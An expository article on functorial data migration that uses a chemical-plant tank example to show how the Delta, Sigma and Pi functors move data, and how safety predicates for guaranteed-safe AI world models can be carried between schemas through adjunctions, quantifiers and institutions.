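# Functorial data migration for carrying predicates between database or model schemas

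## Why would a safety rule have to move from one schema to another?

Functorial data migration is a mathematical method for moving data from one database schema to another. It treats a schema, the plan of a database's tables and columns, as a category, and a change of schema as a functor, a structure-preserving map between categories. Every such functor gives three standard ways of moving data, called Delta, Sigma and Pi. Researchers began to treat schemas as categories in the late 1990s, and Spivak's *Functorial Data Migration* (2010) gave the approach the form that later work has extended.

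A database rule can become meaningless when the database's structure changes. Suppose a chemical plant's model of its storage tanks gives every tank one temperature, `temp`, and the safety rule is "no tank is hotter than 80 °C". The next version of the model replaces `temp` with two variables, `coreTemp` for the middle of the tank and `wallTemp` for its shell. The old rule is now neither true nor false, because it depends on a variable that no longer exists. Somebody has to write a new rule, and the possible replacements can give different results. A tank with its core at 84 °C and its wall at 70 °C breaks an 80 °C limit on the core, but meets the same limit on the wall or on the average of the two, which is 77 °C.

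The same difficulty arises in guaranteed-safe AI, a family of approaches to AI safety that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines by three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, such as a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure. Engineers express the specification in terms of the world model, so they can't state a rule about hot tanks if the model doesn't include temperatures. The certificate also depends on the model. A proof that a controller keeps `temp` at or below 80 is about the old model, and it establishes nothing about the new one until someone specifies how the two are related.

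The variables would change quite often if the research goes as its proponents hope. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract state space can make a specification easier to express and verify, with some loss of accuracy, which gives engineers a reason to keep more than one version. They also mention methods that start from a coarse model and refine it step by step. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they interact with their environment, while building the symbolic abstraction used for verification. This is a vision rather than a finished system, but such agents would routinely introduce new variables. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions, but acknowledges that sound abstractions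 of physical laws remain hard to construct.

Such changes have long caused problems in ordinary databases. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (Fong and Spivak, 2018) describes an airline with two databases, one with separate tables for economy and first-class seats and the other with a single table of seats. It also reports a belief that more than half of all migration projects fail. Spivak's own examples include a company that outgrows its integer type at around 32,000 employees, and a change that halves the price of every share. Halving the prices would silently break any rule that contains a price threshold.

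### Schemas as categories

A category consists of objects, arrows between objects, an identity arrow on each object, and a way to compose two arrows whenever one ends where the other begins. Composition must be associative, and composing an arrow with an identity must leave it unchanged.

In the old tank model, the objects are three tables, Tank, Site and Alarm, and a value type, Number. The arrows are the columns. `temp` runs from Tank to Number, `site` from Tank to Site, and `guards` from Alarm to Tank. `overflow` runs from Tank back to Tank and maps each tank to the one that catches its spill. A column such as `site`, whose entries point to rows of a table, is a foreign key. Composing columns means following them one after another, so `overflow.site` leads from a tank to the site of its overflow tank.

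The engineers also know that a tank and its overflow tank always stand on the same site, and they record this as a path equation, `overflow.site = site`. Spivak defines a schema as a graph of this sort plus an equivalence relation on its paths, where equivalent paths must stay equivalent when extended at either end. It follows from `overflow.site = site` that `overflow.overflow.site = site`, and so on for any number of overflows. The equation therefore makes all of the infinitely many paths from Tank to Site equivalent.

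A functor maps the objects and arrows of one category to those of another, preserving identities and composites. Spivak shows that schemas and the mappings between them form a category equivalent to that of small categories and functors. He therefore says that every theorem about small categories becomes a theorem about databases.

The data, called an instance, is also a functor. It maps the schema to the category of sets and functions, assigning each table a set of rows and each column a function on those rows. Here is an instance of the old schema.

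| Tank | temp | overflow | site |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 71 | t2 | north |
| t2 | 64 | t2 | north |
| t3 | 78 | t3 | south |

The Site table has the rows north and south, and the Alarm table has a1, a2 and a3, which guard t1, t2 and t3 respectively. Since a functor preserves composition, the path equation has to hold on every row. For example, the overflow tank of t1 is t2, and both tanks are at the north site. If t2 were at the south site and t1 stayed at north, the equation would fail and the data would not be an instance of the schema.

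Instances also have maps between them, called natural transformations. A natural transformation compares two functors with the same source and the same target. For each object of the source, it picks an arrow from the first functor's value to the second's, and these arrows must be compatible with how the functors act on arrows. For instances, this means a function on the rows of each table that respects the columns. Suppose the plant adds a fourth tank. The map that sends each old row to its copy in the enlarged instance is a natural transformation. For example, copying t1 and then looking up its overflow tank gives t2, and so does looking up the overflow tank first and then copying that row. Spivak uses such maps to describe updates. Read forwards, they insert or merge rows, and read backwards, they delete or split them.

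### Why the numbers have to stay fixed

As described so far, the formalism would be unusable for safety rules because it treats Number as just another object, which an instance can fill with any set. Swapping the labels 78 and 95 throughout the table above produces an isomorphic instance, which category theory treats as interchangeable with the original. But the original obeys the 80 °C rule, and the copy breaks it.

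Schultz and Wisnesky (2015) call this the attribute problem in *Algebraic Data Integration*. In their example, the names in a staff table change from Alice, Bob and Sue to Amy, Bill and Susan, and the two tables are mathematically indistinguishable. Some values in a database, such as machine-generated row labels, are arbitrary, but others are not. Their remedy is the type side, a fixed theory of value types and the operations on them, which every schema extends and no schema mapping may alter. A type side for SQL would contain strings, integers and a function that gives the length of a string. One for the tanks would contain numbers, truth values and the comparison `>`. *Algebraic Databases* (2016) develops the full mathematics of such schemas.

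With a type side, the tank rule can become part of the schema, as the equation `(t.temp > 80) = false` for every tank t. Schultz and Wisnesky permit equations that apply type-side operations to the columns of a row. In their system an instance is itself a set of equations, so data for a tank at 95 °C would let the system prove that true equals false. The instance would then be inconsistent, rather than the tank being rejected as a bad row. Each equation in a schema must concern a single row, so "no two tanks on one site are both above 75 °C" is not allowed. Schultz and Wisnesky impose such restrictions to ensure that Pi always exists.

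Fong and Spivak stress that one can prove in advance that data moved by functorial migration will fit the target schema and satisfy all its constraints. This guarantee covers only constraints already written into the target schema, so it does not supply the new version of a rule that exists only in the old schema or in an accompanying safety document.

### Mappings between schemas

A schema mapping is a functor from one schema to another. It sends tables to tables and columns to paths, preserves the path equations, and leaves the type side unchanged. In Schultz and Wisnesky's version, a column can also map to an expression that combines paths with type-side operations.

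A mapping from the old tank schema S to the new schema T can send Tank, Site, Alarm and most of the columns to their namesakes, but it has to send `temp` to a number that T can compute from a row of Tank. That number could be `coreTemp`, `wallTemp` or, if the type side includes a maximum operation, `max(coreTemp, wallTemp)`. All of these satisfy the definition of a mapping, so the engineer has to choose. There is also a mapping from T to S that sends both `coreTemp` and `wallTemp` to `temp`, so it is misleading to speak of "the" mapping between two versions of a model, even in a case this small.

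Two of the three ways of moving data along a mapping depend on adjunctions. Fong and Spivak define a functor L from a category C to a category D as left adjoint to a functor R from D to C when, for every c in C and d in D, the arrows from L(c) to d correspond one-to-one with the arrows from c to R(d). This correspondence must also be natural, meaning compatible with composition on both sides.

The temperature column offers a small example. Any ordered set is a category with a single arrow from x to y when x ≤ y. Let one category be the real numbers, for true temperatures, and the other the whole numbers, for a gauge that shows whole degrees. The inclusion of the whole numbers in the reals is a functor, and it has an adjoint on each side:

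- Rounding up is its left adjoint, because ⌈x⌉ ≤ n exactly when x ≤ n.
- Rounding down is its right adjoint, because n ≤ ⌊x⌋ exactly when n ≤ x.

A gauge that rounds up therefore preserves the rule "at most 80" without error. A gauge that rounds down does not, since a tank at 80.6 °C shows as 80 and passes. It would, however, be the right gauge for a rule against freezing, "at least 5". Delta corresponds to the inclusion here, with Sigma as its left adjoint and Pi as its right adjoint. There may be many maps between two instances but at most one between two numbers, so a matching of whole sets of maps replaces "exactly when".

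### A schema is not a state space

People call both the schema and the state space "the model", so the two are easy to confuse. A schema has a handful of objects, and Tank is one of them whether the plant owns three tanks or three hundred. A state space is a set whose points are whole assignments of values. If the plant's three tanks, its sites and its alarms stay as they are and only the temperatures vary, then a state of the old model is a list of three numbers and a state of the new model is a list of six. The table above is the point (71, 64, 78) in the old model's state space.

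Splitting `temp` changes both the schema and the state space. In the schema, two arrows from Tank to Number replace one. To relate the old and new state spaces, one would naturally look for a coarse-graining map, a function that sends each detailed state to the less detailed state that describes it, for example by keeping the higher of each tank's two temperatures. This map is a function between sets of points, not a functor between schemas.

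The schema mapping that sends `temp` to `max(coreTemp, wallTemp)` determines that coarse-graining map. The mapping goes from the old schema to the new one, while the function it determines goes from new states to old ones. Some functions on states do not come from any schema mapping of this kind. One example is the function that replaces each tank's temperature with the average over its site. An expression for a row can reach other rows only through that row's own columns, and no column of Tank leads to all the other tanks at its site.

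A rule can take two forms. It can be a subset of the state space, here the set of all triples in which no number exceeds 80, or it can be a sentence in the language of the schema, about tanks and their `temp`. Each sentence defines the subset of states in which it is true, but two sentences may define the same subset, and a given subset may not be definable by any sentence of the desired form. *Characterizing Data Dependencies Then and Now* (Kolaitis and Pieris, 2024) surveys theorems on which collections of databases can be defined by a finite set of sentences of a given form. It assumes throughout that a collection is closed under isomorphism, and its sentences contain no constants. In that setting, a number like 80 is interchangeable with any other value, and distinguishing it requires a type side or something equivalent.

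### Predicates, bans and dependencies

A safety predicate, in the broadest sense, is any condition that separates acceptable states or instances from unacceptable ones, such as "the average temperature on each site stays below 70 °C". The sample instance fails this condition because the only tank in the south yard is at 78 °C. Many useful rules have a more regular form, which matters when data moves.

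A denial constraint says that no row, or no pair of rows, meets every condition in a given list, written ¬(P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₘ). The tank rule is the simplest kind, with one row and one condition: for every tank t, ¬(t.temp > 80). *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) uses very similar rules on New York housing data, including one that no property in Manhattan has more than four bedrooms. A condition can compare a column with a constant or with a column of another row, and *EviDC* (2026), which concerns the automatic discovery of denial constraints, separates those that contain constants from those that do not. Because the tank rule contains a constant, it may need to change even when no variable has split or merged. If the next version of the model records Fahrenheit, for example, the 80 has to become 176.

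An embedded dependency has the form "whenever this pattern occurs, that pattern occurs too, or these values are equal". "Every tank has an alarm" is an example: for each row t of Tank there exists a row a of Alarm with a.guards = t. Kolaitis and Pieris call this a tuple-generating dependency and give its general form as

∀x ∀y (φ(x, y) → ∃z ψ(x, z)),

where x, y and z stand for lists of variables and φ and ψ are conjunctions of atomic statements that certain rows are in certain tables. The variant that ends in an equation, ∀x (φ(x) → xᵢ = xⱼ), is an equality-generating dependency. "Two alarms that guard the same tank are the same alarm" has that form.

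Path equations cannot express the alarm rule. Schultz and Wisnesky point out that embedded dependencies can express every constraint in their purely equational system, but that system cannot express every embedded dependency. One can add the missing constraints to a schema, but Pi may then no longer exist. *Database queries and constraints via lifting problems* (2012) gives a categorical form for such constraints. Each constraint is a map from a pattern W to a pattern R, and an instance satisfies it if every occurrence of W in the data extends to an occurrence of R. For the alarm rule, W is a tank and R is a tank with an alarm that guards it. Some constraints cannot be written in this form either, for example that one table is the union of two others.

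*Strongly First Order Disjunctive Embedded Dependencies in Team Semantics* (2025) describes embedded dependencies as expressive enough to capture virtually all the other classes of dependency in the literature. Under Kolaitis and Pieris's definitions, however, they cannot express outright bans, such as "no tank is its own overflow tank". A database whose only element is a tank that is its own overflow tank violates this ban. If every relation in the database holds of that element, the database still satisfies every embedded dependency, because whatever a dependency requires is already there and any two values are equal. No set of embedded dependencies is therefore equivalent to the ban. Expressing it requires the disjunctive form, which permits a choice among several conclusions, with an empty list of conclusions.

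The two shapes also respond differently to changes in the data. Deleting rows can never break a denial constraint, and adding rows can never repair one. Both can happen with "every tank has an alarm", since deleting alarm a1 breaks the rule and adding a new alarm on t1 repairs it.

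## What do the three migration functors do to data?

Migration can add rows, drop rows and create new values, so its effect on a rule depends on which functor moves the data. Suppose one team at the plant logs core temperatures and another logs wall temperatures. The schema S has a table for each log, Core and Wall, and an instance I has two entries in each.

| Core | name | coreTemp |
|---|---|---|
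| c1 | A | 70 |
| c2 | B | 84 |

| Wall | name | wallTemp |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | A | 78 |
| w2 | C | 60 |

Nobody has measured the wall of tank B or the core of tank C. The target schema T has a single table, Tank, with the columns `name`, `coreTemp` and `wallTemp`. The mapping F from S to T sends both Core and Wall to Tank, and each column to the column of the same name. The safety rule is that no temperature exceeds 80 °C, and entry c2 violates it.

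### Delta: copying back along the mapping

Delta turns T-instances into S-instances, so it runs against the direction of F. It is the simplest of the three, because F already determines where all the data comes from. To fill Core, one looks up where F sends it, finds Tank, and copies Tank's rows. To fill a column of Core, one follows the corresponding path in T. In symbols, Delta composes a T-instance J with F:

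Δ(J) = J ∘ F.

Take a Tank table with the rows (A, 70, 78) and (B, 84, 79). Delta produces a Core table with (A, 70) and (B, 84), and a Wall table with (A, 78) and (B, 79). Database programmers call these projections of Tank. Spivak notes that, more generally, Delta can rename, delete and duplicate tables and columns. It never creates new values, and it drops a column of T only if F maps nothing to that column. If Tank also had a `pressure` column, neither the Core table nor the Wall table would contain it, so a violation of a pressure limit would not show up in the migrated data.

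F can also send a column of S to a longer path in T, or to the trivial path, which stays at the same table. Fong and Spivak use the trivial path to draw a machine's behaviour as a graph. In their example, T has one table of states, with a column `next` that gives the state that follows. S has a table of arrows and a table of vertices, and F sends an arrow's source to the trivial path and its target to `next`. Delta then turns a machine with seven states into a graph with seven vertices and seven arrows, one for each transition.

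### Sigma: unions and invented values

Moving data from S to T is harder, because several tables of S may map to the same table of T, and some tables or columns of T may have no counterpart in S. Sigma handles this with colimits, and Pi with limits. A colimit places sets side by side and merges any elements that the functions between them connect. A limit is the set of all ways to choose one element from each set so that every function carries chosen elements to chosen elements.

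Fong and Spivak apply Sigma and Pi to a log of six emails among six people, with a target schema that has one table and no columns. Sigma produces two rows, one for each group of people in contact with one another. Pi produces a single row, for the only email whose sender is also its recipient.

To fill a table t of T, Sigma collects the rows of every S-table whose image has a path into t. If there are several such paths, the rows enter once for each path. Sigma then merges rows wherever a column of S connects them. Written as a formula, this is

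Σ(I)(t) = colim I(s), over all pairs (s, p) with p a path from F(s) to t.

*Fast Left Kan Extensions Using The Chase* (Meyers, Spivak and Wisnesky, 2022) gives the formula using a comma category, F/t, whose objects are these pairs. An arrow from (s, p) to (s′, p′) is an arrow g of S from s to s′ such that following F(g) and then p′ gives the same path as p. These arrows determine which rows merge.

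For the Tank table, the only path into Tank is the trivial one, so the pairs are Core and Wall, each with the trivial path. No column of S connects Core to Wall, so nothing merges, and the result has 2 + 2 = 4 rows:

| Tank | name | coreTemp | wallTemp |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | A | 70 | c1.wallTemp |
| c2 | B | 84 | c2.wallTemp |
| w1 | A | w1.coreTemp | 78 |
| w2 | C | w2.coreTemp | 60 |

Tank B is still in the data at 84 °C, so the violation remains visible. Tank A appears twice because nothing in S establishes that c1 and w1 describe the same tank. A shared name is not enough, since two tanks could have the same name.

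Entries such as `c1.wallTemp` are labelled nulls, placeholders for unknown values. The same formula produces them when t is Number. Core maps to Tank, and the path `wallTemp` runs from Tank to Number, so Core together with `wallTemp` is one of the pairs. But Core has no `wallTemp` column to connect its rows to existing numbers, so each of its two rows adds a new element to Number. Wall's two rows do the same through `coreTemp`, which makes four nulls in all. Each null has its own label, so one can later set it equal to a measured value or to another null. Spivak gives the example of learning that two people have the same salary without learning what it is.

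This calculation treats Number as an ordinary table, as Spivak's original model does. With a fixed type side, the operations on numbers must also apply to every new value, so the result must contain `c1.wallTemp + 1`, `max(c1.wallTemp, 80)` and so on. For this reason, *Algebraic Databases* gives no general formula for the contents of a single table under Sigma. The whole result is still easy to describe by listing the rows of I and the equations between their values, then applying F to every table and column name in the list. The statement "c1 is a row of Core with `coreTemp` 70" becomes "c1 is a row of Tank with `coreTemp` 70". This doesn't determine the wall temperature of c1, so `c1.wallTemp > 80` equals neither true nor false.

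Sigma can also create whole rows. If T gave every tank a site and S had no sites, Sigma would create four sites, one for each row of Tank. *Algebraic Databases* gives a larger example in which the target schema assigns employees to teams and the source has no teams. Sigma creates a team for each of the seven employees. A path equation in the target puts employees on the same team as their managers, so Sigma then merges the seven teams into four. Without enough equations, the process may never end. If T gave every tank an overflow tank, with no equation to limit the chain, Sigma would create `c1.overflow`, `c1.overflow.overflow` and so on forever.

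Recording in S which entries belong together avoids the duplicate rows for tank A. Meyers and colleagues give the example of a university with five faculty members, four students and two teaching assistants, each of whom is both a faculty member and a student. The target schema adds a table of persons, and a path equation ensures that each assistant maps to the same person through the faculty table as through the student table, so Sigma gives 5 + 4 − 2 = 7 persons.

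The plant could do the same by adding a table Match to S, with one foreign key to Core and another to Wall. It would contain a single row that points to c1 and w1. If F sends Match to Tank and both foreign keys to the trivial path, Sigma merges c1 with w1 and gives three rows:

| name | coreTemp | wallTemp |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 78 |
| B | 84 | unknown |
| C | unknown | 60 |

Schultz and Wisnesky obtain a similar merger with a foreign key directly from one table to the other. That would fail here because a foreign key must have a value in every row, and B has no wall entry to point to. Matching is also risky, because merging two entries that disagree about a value forces the two values to be equal.

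### Pi: joins and missing rows

Pi builds a row of t from everything that such a row would have to determine in S. It considers every S-table whose image t has a path to, again once for each path, and chooses one row from each. Every set of choices that agrees along all the columns becomes one row of t:

Π(I)(t) = lim I(s), over all pairs (s, p) with p a path from t to F(s).

For the Tank table, the pairs are Core and Wall with the trivial path, and the types of names and numbers with the paths `name`, `coreTemp` and `wallTemp`. Choosing a Core entry and a Wall entry determines all the other choices. The two entries must have the same name, because F sends both `name` columns to the single `name` column of Tank. Of the four possible pairs, only c1 and w1 agree, so Pi gives one row:

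| Tank | name | coreTemp | wallTemp |
|---|---|---|---|
| (c1, w1) | A | 70 | 78 |

Database programmers call this a join. It drops tanks B and C because each appears in only one log. The original data violated the 80 °C limit, but the migrated data satisfies it because tank B, which was too hot, is no longer in the table. This is the correct result under Pi's definition, and it is a valid T-instance, so a verifier that checked only the new table would miss the violation.

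The violation can also reappear for a misleading reason. If someone logs a wall temperature of 79 °C for tank B, Pi produces a second row, (B, 84, 79), which breaks the rule. The new reading is within the limit, but adding it reveals a violation that was already in the core log.

Pi can also remove tank B for a different reason, even when both logs are complete. If the engineers write the rule into T as the equation `(t.coreTemp > 80) = false`, Pi keeps only the pairs that satisfy the equation and discards (B, 84, 79). *Algebraic Databases* uses this effect deliberately to query data. In its example, seven employees and three departments form 21 pairs, and a target schema with two extra equations reduces them to the three that meet the query's conditions. For a safety rule, however, this effect means that Pi can guarantee the migrated data satisfies the target's constraints by leaving out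 the dangerous rows instead of flagging them.

Pi can also produce more rows than it started with. Schultz and Wisnesky join a table of three names and salaries to a table of three ages, with no column in common. Pi returns all nine pairs, while Sigma returns six rows. When they add a foreign key that links each name to one age, both functors return the same three rows. Spivak's original example is closer to the tanks, with staff lists of three and four people and two people in common. Pi returns two rows and Sigma returns seven, including two for each person on both lists.

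### The adjunctions

None of these results depends on a choice of how to combine the tables. Once F is fixed, Sigma is the left adjoint of Delta and Pi is its right adjoint, which mathematicians write as Σ ⊣ Δ ⊣ Π. For every S-instance I and T-instance J, there are therefore two one-to-one correspondences:

- maps from Σ(I) to J correspond to maps from I to Δ(J);
- maps from Δ(J) to I correspond to maps from J to Π(I).

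A functor has at most one left adjoint and one right adjoint, up to a unique isomorphism. F therefore determines everything in Σ(I) and Π(I) except the arbitrary row labels.

Suppose inspectors complete a survey of the plant, J, with the rows (A, 70, 78), (B, 84, 82) and (C, 65, 60). Every log entry in I matches a tank in the survey, which gives a map from I to Δ(J). By the first correspondence, exactly one map from Σ(I) to J corresponds to it. This map sends both rows for tank A to the same tank and replaces the four nulls with the measured values 78, 82, 70 and 65. Σ(I) has such a map to any T-instance in which every log entry has a match, so it contains only what the logs and the schemas imply.

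Π has the opposite property. Each map from the projections of a T-instance J into the logs corresponds to exactly one map from J into Π(I). The survey's projections do not map into the logs, because the logs have no entry for the wall of tank B.

Each adjunction comes with two maps, a unit and a counit, which compare an instance with the result of migrating it to the other schema and back. Both come from applying the adjunction's correspondence to identity maps. For example, the identity map from Σ(I) to itself corresponds to the unit, a map from I to Δ(Σ(I)).

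| Map | Role | Effect in the tank example |
|---|---|---|
| η: I → Δ(Σ(I)) | unit of Σ ⊣ Δ | sends each log entry to its copy in the projections of the four-row table |
| ε: Σ(Δ(J)) → J | counit of Σ ⊣ Δ | sends the two half-empty copies of each tank to the original tank, and each null to the real value |
| θ: J → Π(Δ(J)) | unit of Δ ⊣ Π | sends each tank to the row that rejoins its own core and wall readings |
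| κ: Δ(Π(I)) → I | counit of Δ ⊣ Π | sends the surviving entries for tank A to the originals, c1 and w1 |

Because Pi has dropped the missing tanks, κ maps nothing to c2 or w2. An engineer can therefore find what Pi has lost by migrating the result back with Delta and looking for log entries that κ maps nothing to.

The map θ can reveal the reverse problem, extra rows. Suppose a Tank table has two tanks named A, with core and wall temperatures of (70, 60) and (84, 78). Both obey the plant's rule that no core may be more than 20 degrees hotter than its wall. Delta separates the core readings from the wall readings, leaving only the name to connect them. Pi then joins every core reading to every wall reading, which gives four rows instead of two. One of the extra rows, (84, 60), matches no real tank and breaks the rule by four degrees.

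Units and counits satisfy two equations for each adjunction, which Schultz and Wisnesky include in their definition:

- for Σ ⊣ Δ: Δ(ε) ∘ η = id on Δ(J), and ε ∘ Σ(η) = id on Σ(I);
- for Δ ⊣ Π: κ ∘ Δ(θ) = id on Δ(J), and Π(κ) ∘ θ = id on Π(I).

If the logs are the projections of some complete Tank table, the equation κ ∘ Δ(θ) = id implies that every log entry is in the image of κ, so Pi loses no entries. In the example, Pi can drop tank B only because the logs do not come from any such table. Similarly, the equation Δ(ε) ∘ η = id implies that η never merges two entries of logs that Delta has produced.

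All three functors also act on maps between instances. If the plant adds an entry to a log, Sigma and Pi each turn the map from the old logs to the new ones into a map from the old Tank table to the new one. Spivak uses this to carry updates from one schema to the other. But he points out that all the round trips restore the original data, up to isomorphism, only if F is an equivalence of categories. Adding foreign keys from Core to Wall and back, with equations that make them inverses, would make F an equivalence. Every core entry would then need exactly one wall entry, so the logs above would no longer be a valid instance.

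### From sketches to relational algebra

In the work that began the functorial data model, Robert Rosebrugh and co-authors treated schemas as finitely presented categories, but instances contained only meaningless identifiers, so they could not have stored the temperatures. According to *Relational Foundations For Functorial Data Migration* (Spivak and Wisnesky, 2015), this group identified Sigma and Pi but did not recognise Delta as the functor to which both are adjoint.

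Rosebrugh and others also modelled schemas as sketches. A sketch is a category with certain limits and colimits singled out, which its instances must preserve. Sketches can express more constraints than plain categories, but a map between two sketches does not always induce all three migration functors. Spivak returned to plain categories in *Functorial Data Migration*, a 2010 preprint published in *Information and Computation* in 2012. He gave up some expressive power so that every map would induce all three functors.

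Spivak and Wisnesky then showed how to run migrations on ordinary database software. Their query language, FQL, the first of the tools that led to today's CQL, expresses each query as a Delta followed by a Pi and then a Sigma. They translate these queries into relational algebra, the basic operations behind SQL (selection, projection, products and unions), plus an operation that generates new row identifiers. The translated queries run in polynomial time in the size of the data, and any two queries in sequence are equivalent to a single query. These results depend on three conditions.

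All the schemas must be finite, meaning that each has only finitely many distinct paths. Otherwise Pi can turn finite data into an infinite result. Spivak and Wisnesky take a table with two rows, Alice and Bob, and map it to a schema with no equations, in which the table has a column that points back to the same table. Each row of the result is an infinite sequence of Alices and Bobs, and there are uncountably many such rows.

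The mapping used for Pi must match the value columns of the two schemas one-to-one. If the target had a `pressure` column with no counterpart in the logs, Pi would produce a copy of tank A for every possible pressure, including the dangerous ones. Sigma would put a labelled null in that column instead. The tank mapping does not meet the condition because it sends two `name` columns to one. Spivak and Wisnesky expect their results to extend to such cases but prove only the one-to-one version. The condition would be met if names had their own table and the other tables referred to it by foreign key.

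FQL can compute Sigma only if every table of S has exactly the same columns as the table of T it maps to. Sigma is then a plain union and needs no labelled nulls. The tank mapping fails this condition because Core has no `wallTemp` and Wall has no `coreTemp`. So with names in their own table, FQL can compute Pi, which loses tank B, but not Sigma, which keeps it.

Computing Sigma without this restriction requires other methods. Meyers and colleagues use a version of the chase, a procedure from database theory. It repeatedly adds rows that the constraints require and merges rows that the constraints equate, until all the constraints hold. In their benchmarks, their algorithm ran about ten times as fast as the best earlier one they knew of. It finds the result whenever the result is finite. However, their databases consist entirely of labelled nulls, so the algorithm does not by itself distinguish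 a fixed number such as 84 from an arbitrary row label.

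## How can a predicate be carried by functors that carry data?

Delta, Sigma and Pi move tables of data. Since a safety rule is not a table, carrying one with these functors requires first choosing how to represent it mathematically. It can be a set of acceptable states, a sentence in the language of the schema, or a pattern that the data must complete wherever part of it occurs. A set of states can always be moved, but the result may be impossible to write down as a usable rule. A sentence moves exactly along Delta. A pattern is a small instance, so the functors can act on it directly, which gives an exact rule for Pi as well, but not for Sigma.

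### Rules as sets of states

Let f: X → Y be a function between state spaces, such as a coarse-graining map from the detailed states of one model to the coarser states of another. The fibre of a coarse state y is the set of detailed states that f sends to y. A rule on Y is a subset B of Y, and a rule on X is a subset A of X. There is one standard way to carry B back to X, and there are two ways to carry A forward to Y:

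- the preimage, f⁻¹(B) = {x : f(x) ∈ B};
- the existential image, ∃f(A) = {y : some x in the fibre of y is in A};
- the universal image, ∀f(A) = {y : every x in the fibre of y is in A}.

If A is the set of safe states, the existential image contains the coarse states that could be safe, and the universal image contains those that must be. When f does not reach all of Y, some coarse states have empty fibres. These states are in every universal image and no existential image, because they have no detailed states that could be exceptions or examples.

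Two equivalences link the images to the preimage:

- ∃f(A) ⊆ B exactly when A ⊆ f⁻¹(B);
- B ⊆ ∀f(A) exactly when f⁻¹(B) ⊆ A.

Both sides of the equivalence for ∃f mean that f sends every member of A into B. For ∀f, both sides mean that any x with f(x) in B is in A. Subsets ordered by inclusion form a category, as the numbers did in the gauge example, so these equivalences make the existential image left adjoint to the preimage and the universal image right adjoint to it.

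These adjunctions determine which image to use for safety. Setting B = ∀f(A) gives f⁻¹(∀f(A)) ⊆ A, so a system whose coarse state stays in ∀f(A) has a safe detailed state. Any other coarse rule with this guarantee is a subset of ∀f(A), so the universal image is the most permissive sound coarse rule. The existential image is the strictest coarse rule that admits every safe state, but it may also admit unsafe ones.

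Engineers often start from a list of dangerous states instead. This leads to the same rule, because

∀f(A) = Y ∖ ∃f(X ∖ A).

A coarse state is outside ∀f(A) exactly when some member of its fibre is outside A. One can therefore carry the safe set forward with the universal image, or carry the unsafe set forward with the existential image and forbid the result. Carrying the safe set forward with the existential image would be a mistake, because a coarse state whose fibre contains both safe and unsafe states would then count as safe.

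A specification usually consists of several rules that must all hold. According to *Practical Foundations of Mathematics*, left adjoints between ordered sets preserve least upper bounds and right adjoints preserve greatest lower bounds. For subsets, these bounds are unions and intersections respectively. The universal image is a right adjoint, so the universal image of an intersection is the intersection of the universal images, and engineers can carry the rules forward one at a time. The existential image can fail to preserve intersections, because a fibre may contain one state that satisfies the first rule and another that satisfies the second, but no state that satisfies both.

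The adjunctions come from Lawvere's *Adjointness in Foundations* (1969), which defined existential and universal quantification along any map as the left and right adjoints of substitution. If the states in X are pairs (y, z) and f maps (y, z) to y, then ∃f(A) is the set of y for which (y, z) is in A for some z, and ∀f(A) is the set of y for which (y, z) is in A for all z. When the predicates are subsets, substitution is the preimage, and its left adjoint has to be the existential image.

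Another of Lawvere's examples replaces sets with finite categories, and subsets with functors from those categories to finite sets. Substitution along a functor is then composition, and the quantifiers are generalised colimits and limits. These three operations are Delta, Sigma and Pi for finite schemas and finite data, which Spivak used for migration about four decades later. In *A Functorial Query Language*, Spivak and Wisnesky (2014) note that similar operations often appear in logic under the slogan that quantification is adjoint to substitution.

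To recover the three operations on subsets, treat X and Y as categories whose only arrows are identities. An instance on X is then just a set I(x) for each state x. With no paths except trivial ones, the formulas for Sigma and Pi reduce to

Σ(I)(y) = the disjoint union of the sets I(x) with f(x) = y,

Π(I)(y) = the product of the sets I(x) with f(x) = y.

A subset A becomes the instance with one row at each state in A and no rows elsewhere. Delta sends this instance to the one for the preimage of A. Pi gives the universal image, because a product of sets with at most one row each has a row exactly when none of them is empty. Sigma adds up the rows in each fibre, so if two of the three states in the fibre over y are in A, it puts two rows at y. Replacing them with a single row gives the existential image. Lawvere shows that this collapse from sets to subsets is compatible with both quantifiers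 if the axiom of choice holds, since the axiom ensures that a product of non-empty sets is never empty.

The categories in this construction have one object for each state, so they are not the plant's schemas, and the connection with a schema mapping F from S to T is less direct. Delta is a function from T-instances to S-instances, so any set P of acceptable S-instances has a preimage along it, which contains each T-instance J for which Δ(J) is in P. Sigma and Pi are functions in the other direction, so a rule on T has a preimage along each of them. A rule can therefore always move in the direction opposite to the data, but the preimage amounts to the instruction "migrate the data, then check the old rule". An engineer reading the new rule, or a verifier reasoning about it, needs a statement in the vocabulary of the schema the rule has moved to.

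### Rules as sentences

Logicians have a general account of how statements move between vocabularies. Goguen and Burstall (1992), in *Institutions*, introduced the institution as a formal definition of a logical system. It has four parts:

- a category of signatures, which are vocabularies, and changes of vocabulary;
- a set of sentences for each signature;
- a category of models for each signature;
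- a satisfaction relation, which determines the sentences that are true in each model.

A change of vocabulary from S to T translates sentences from S to T, but it turns models of T into models of S. The essential requirement is the satisfaction condition, which Goguen and Burstall sum up as "Truth is invariant under change of notation". For databases, the signatures are schemas, the models are instances, and the operation on models is Delta. For every sentence e on S and every T-instance J, the condition then becomes

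J satisfies F(e) exactly when Δ(J) satisfies e.

F(e) is the sentence e with each table s replaced by F(s) and each column g by the path F(g). The condition holds for every first-order sentence, that is, one built from equations and type-side comparisons with "and", "or", "not", "for every row" and "there exists a row". By definition, the rows of table s in Δ(J) are the rows of F(s) in J, and the column g in Δ(J) is the path F(g) in J, so every expression in e has the same value in Δ(J) as its translation has in J. The type side is fixed, so 80 and `>` also mean the same in both. Each equation or comparison is therefore true in Δ(J) exactly when its translation is true in J. "And", "or" and "not" preserve this, and so do the quantifiers, because each variable ranges over the same rows.

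For the two temperature logs, the rule "no entry in Core is above 80" becomes "no tank has a `coreTemp` above 80". A Tank table satisfies the new rule exactly when the Core log that Delta extracts from it satisfies the old one.

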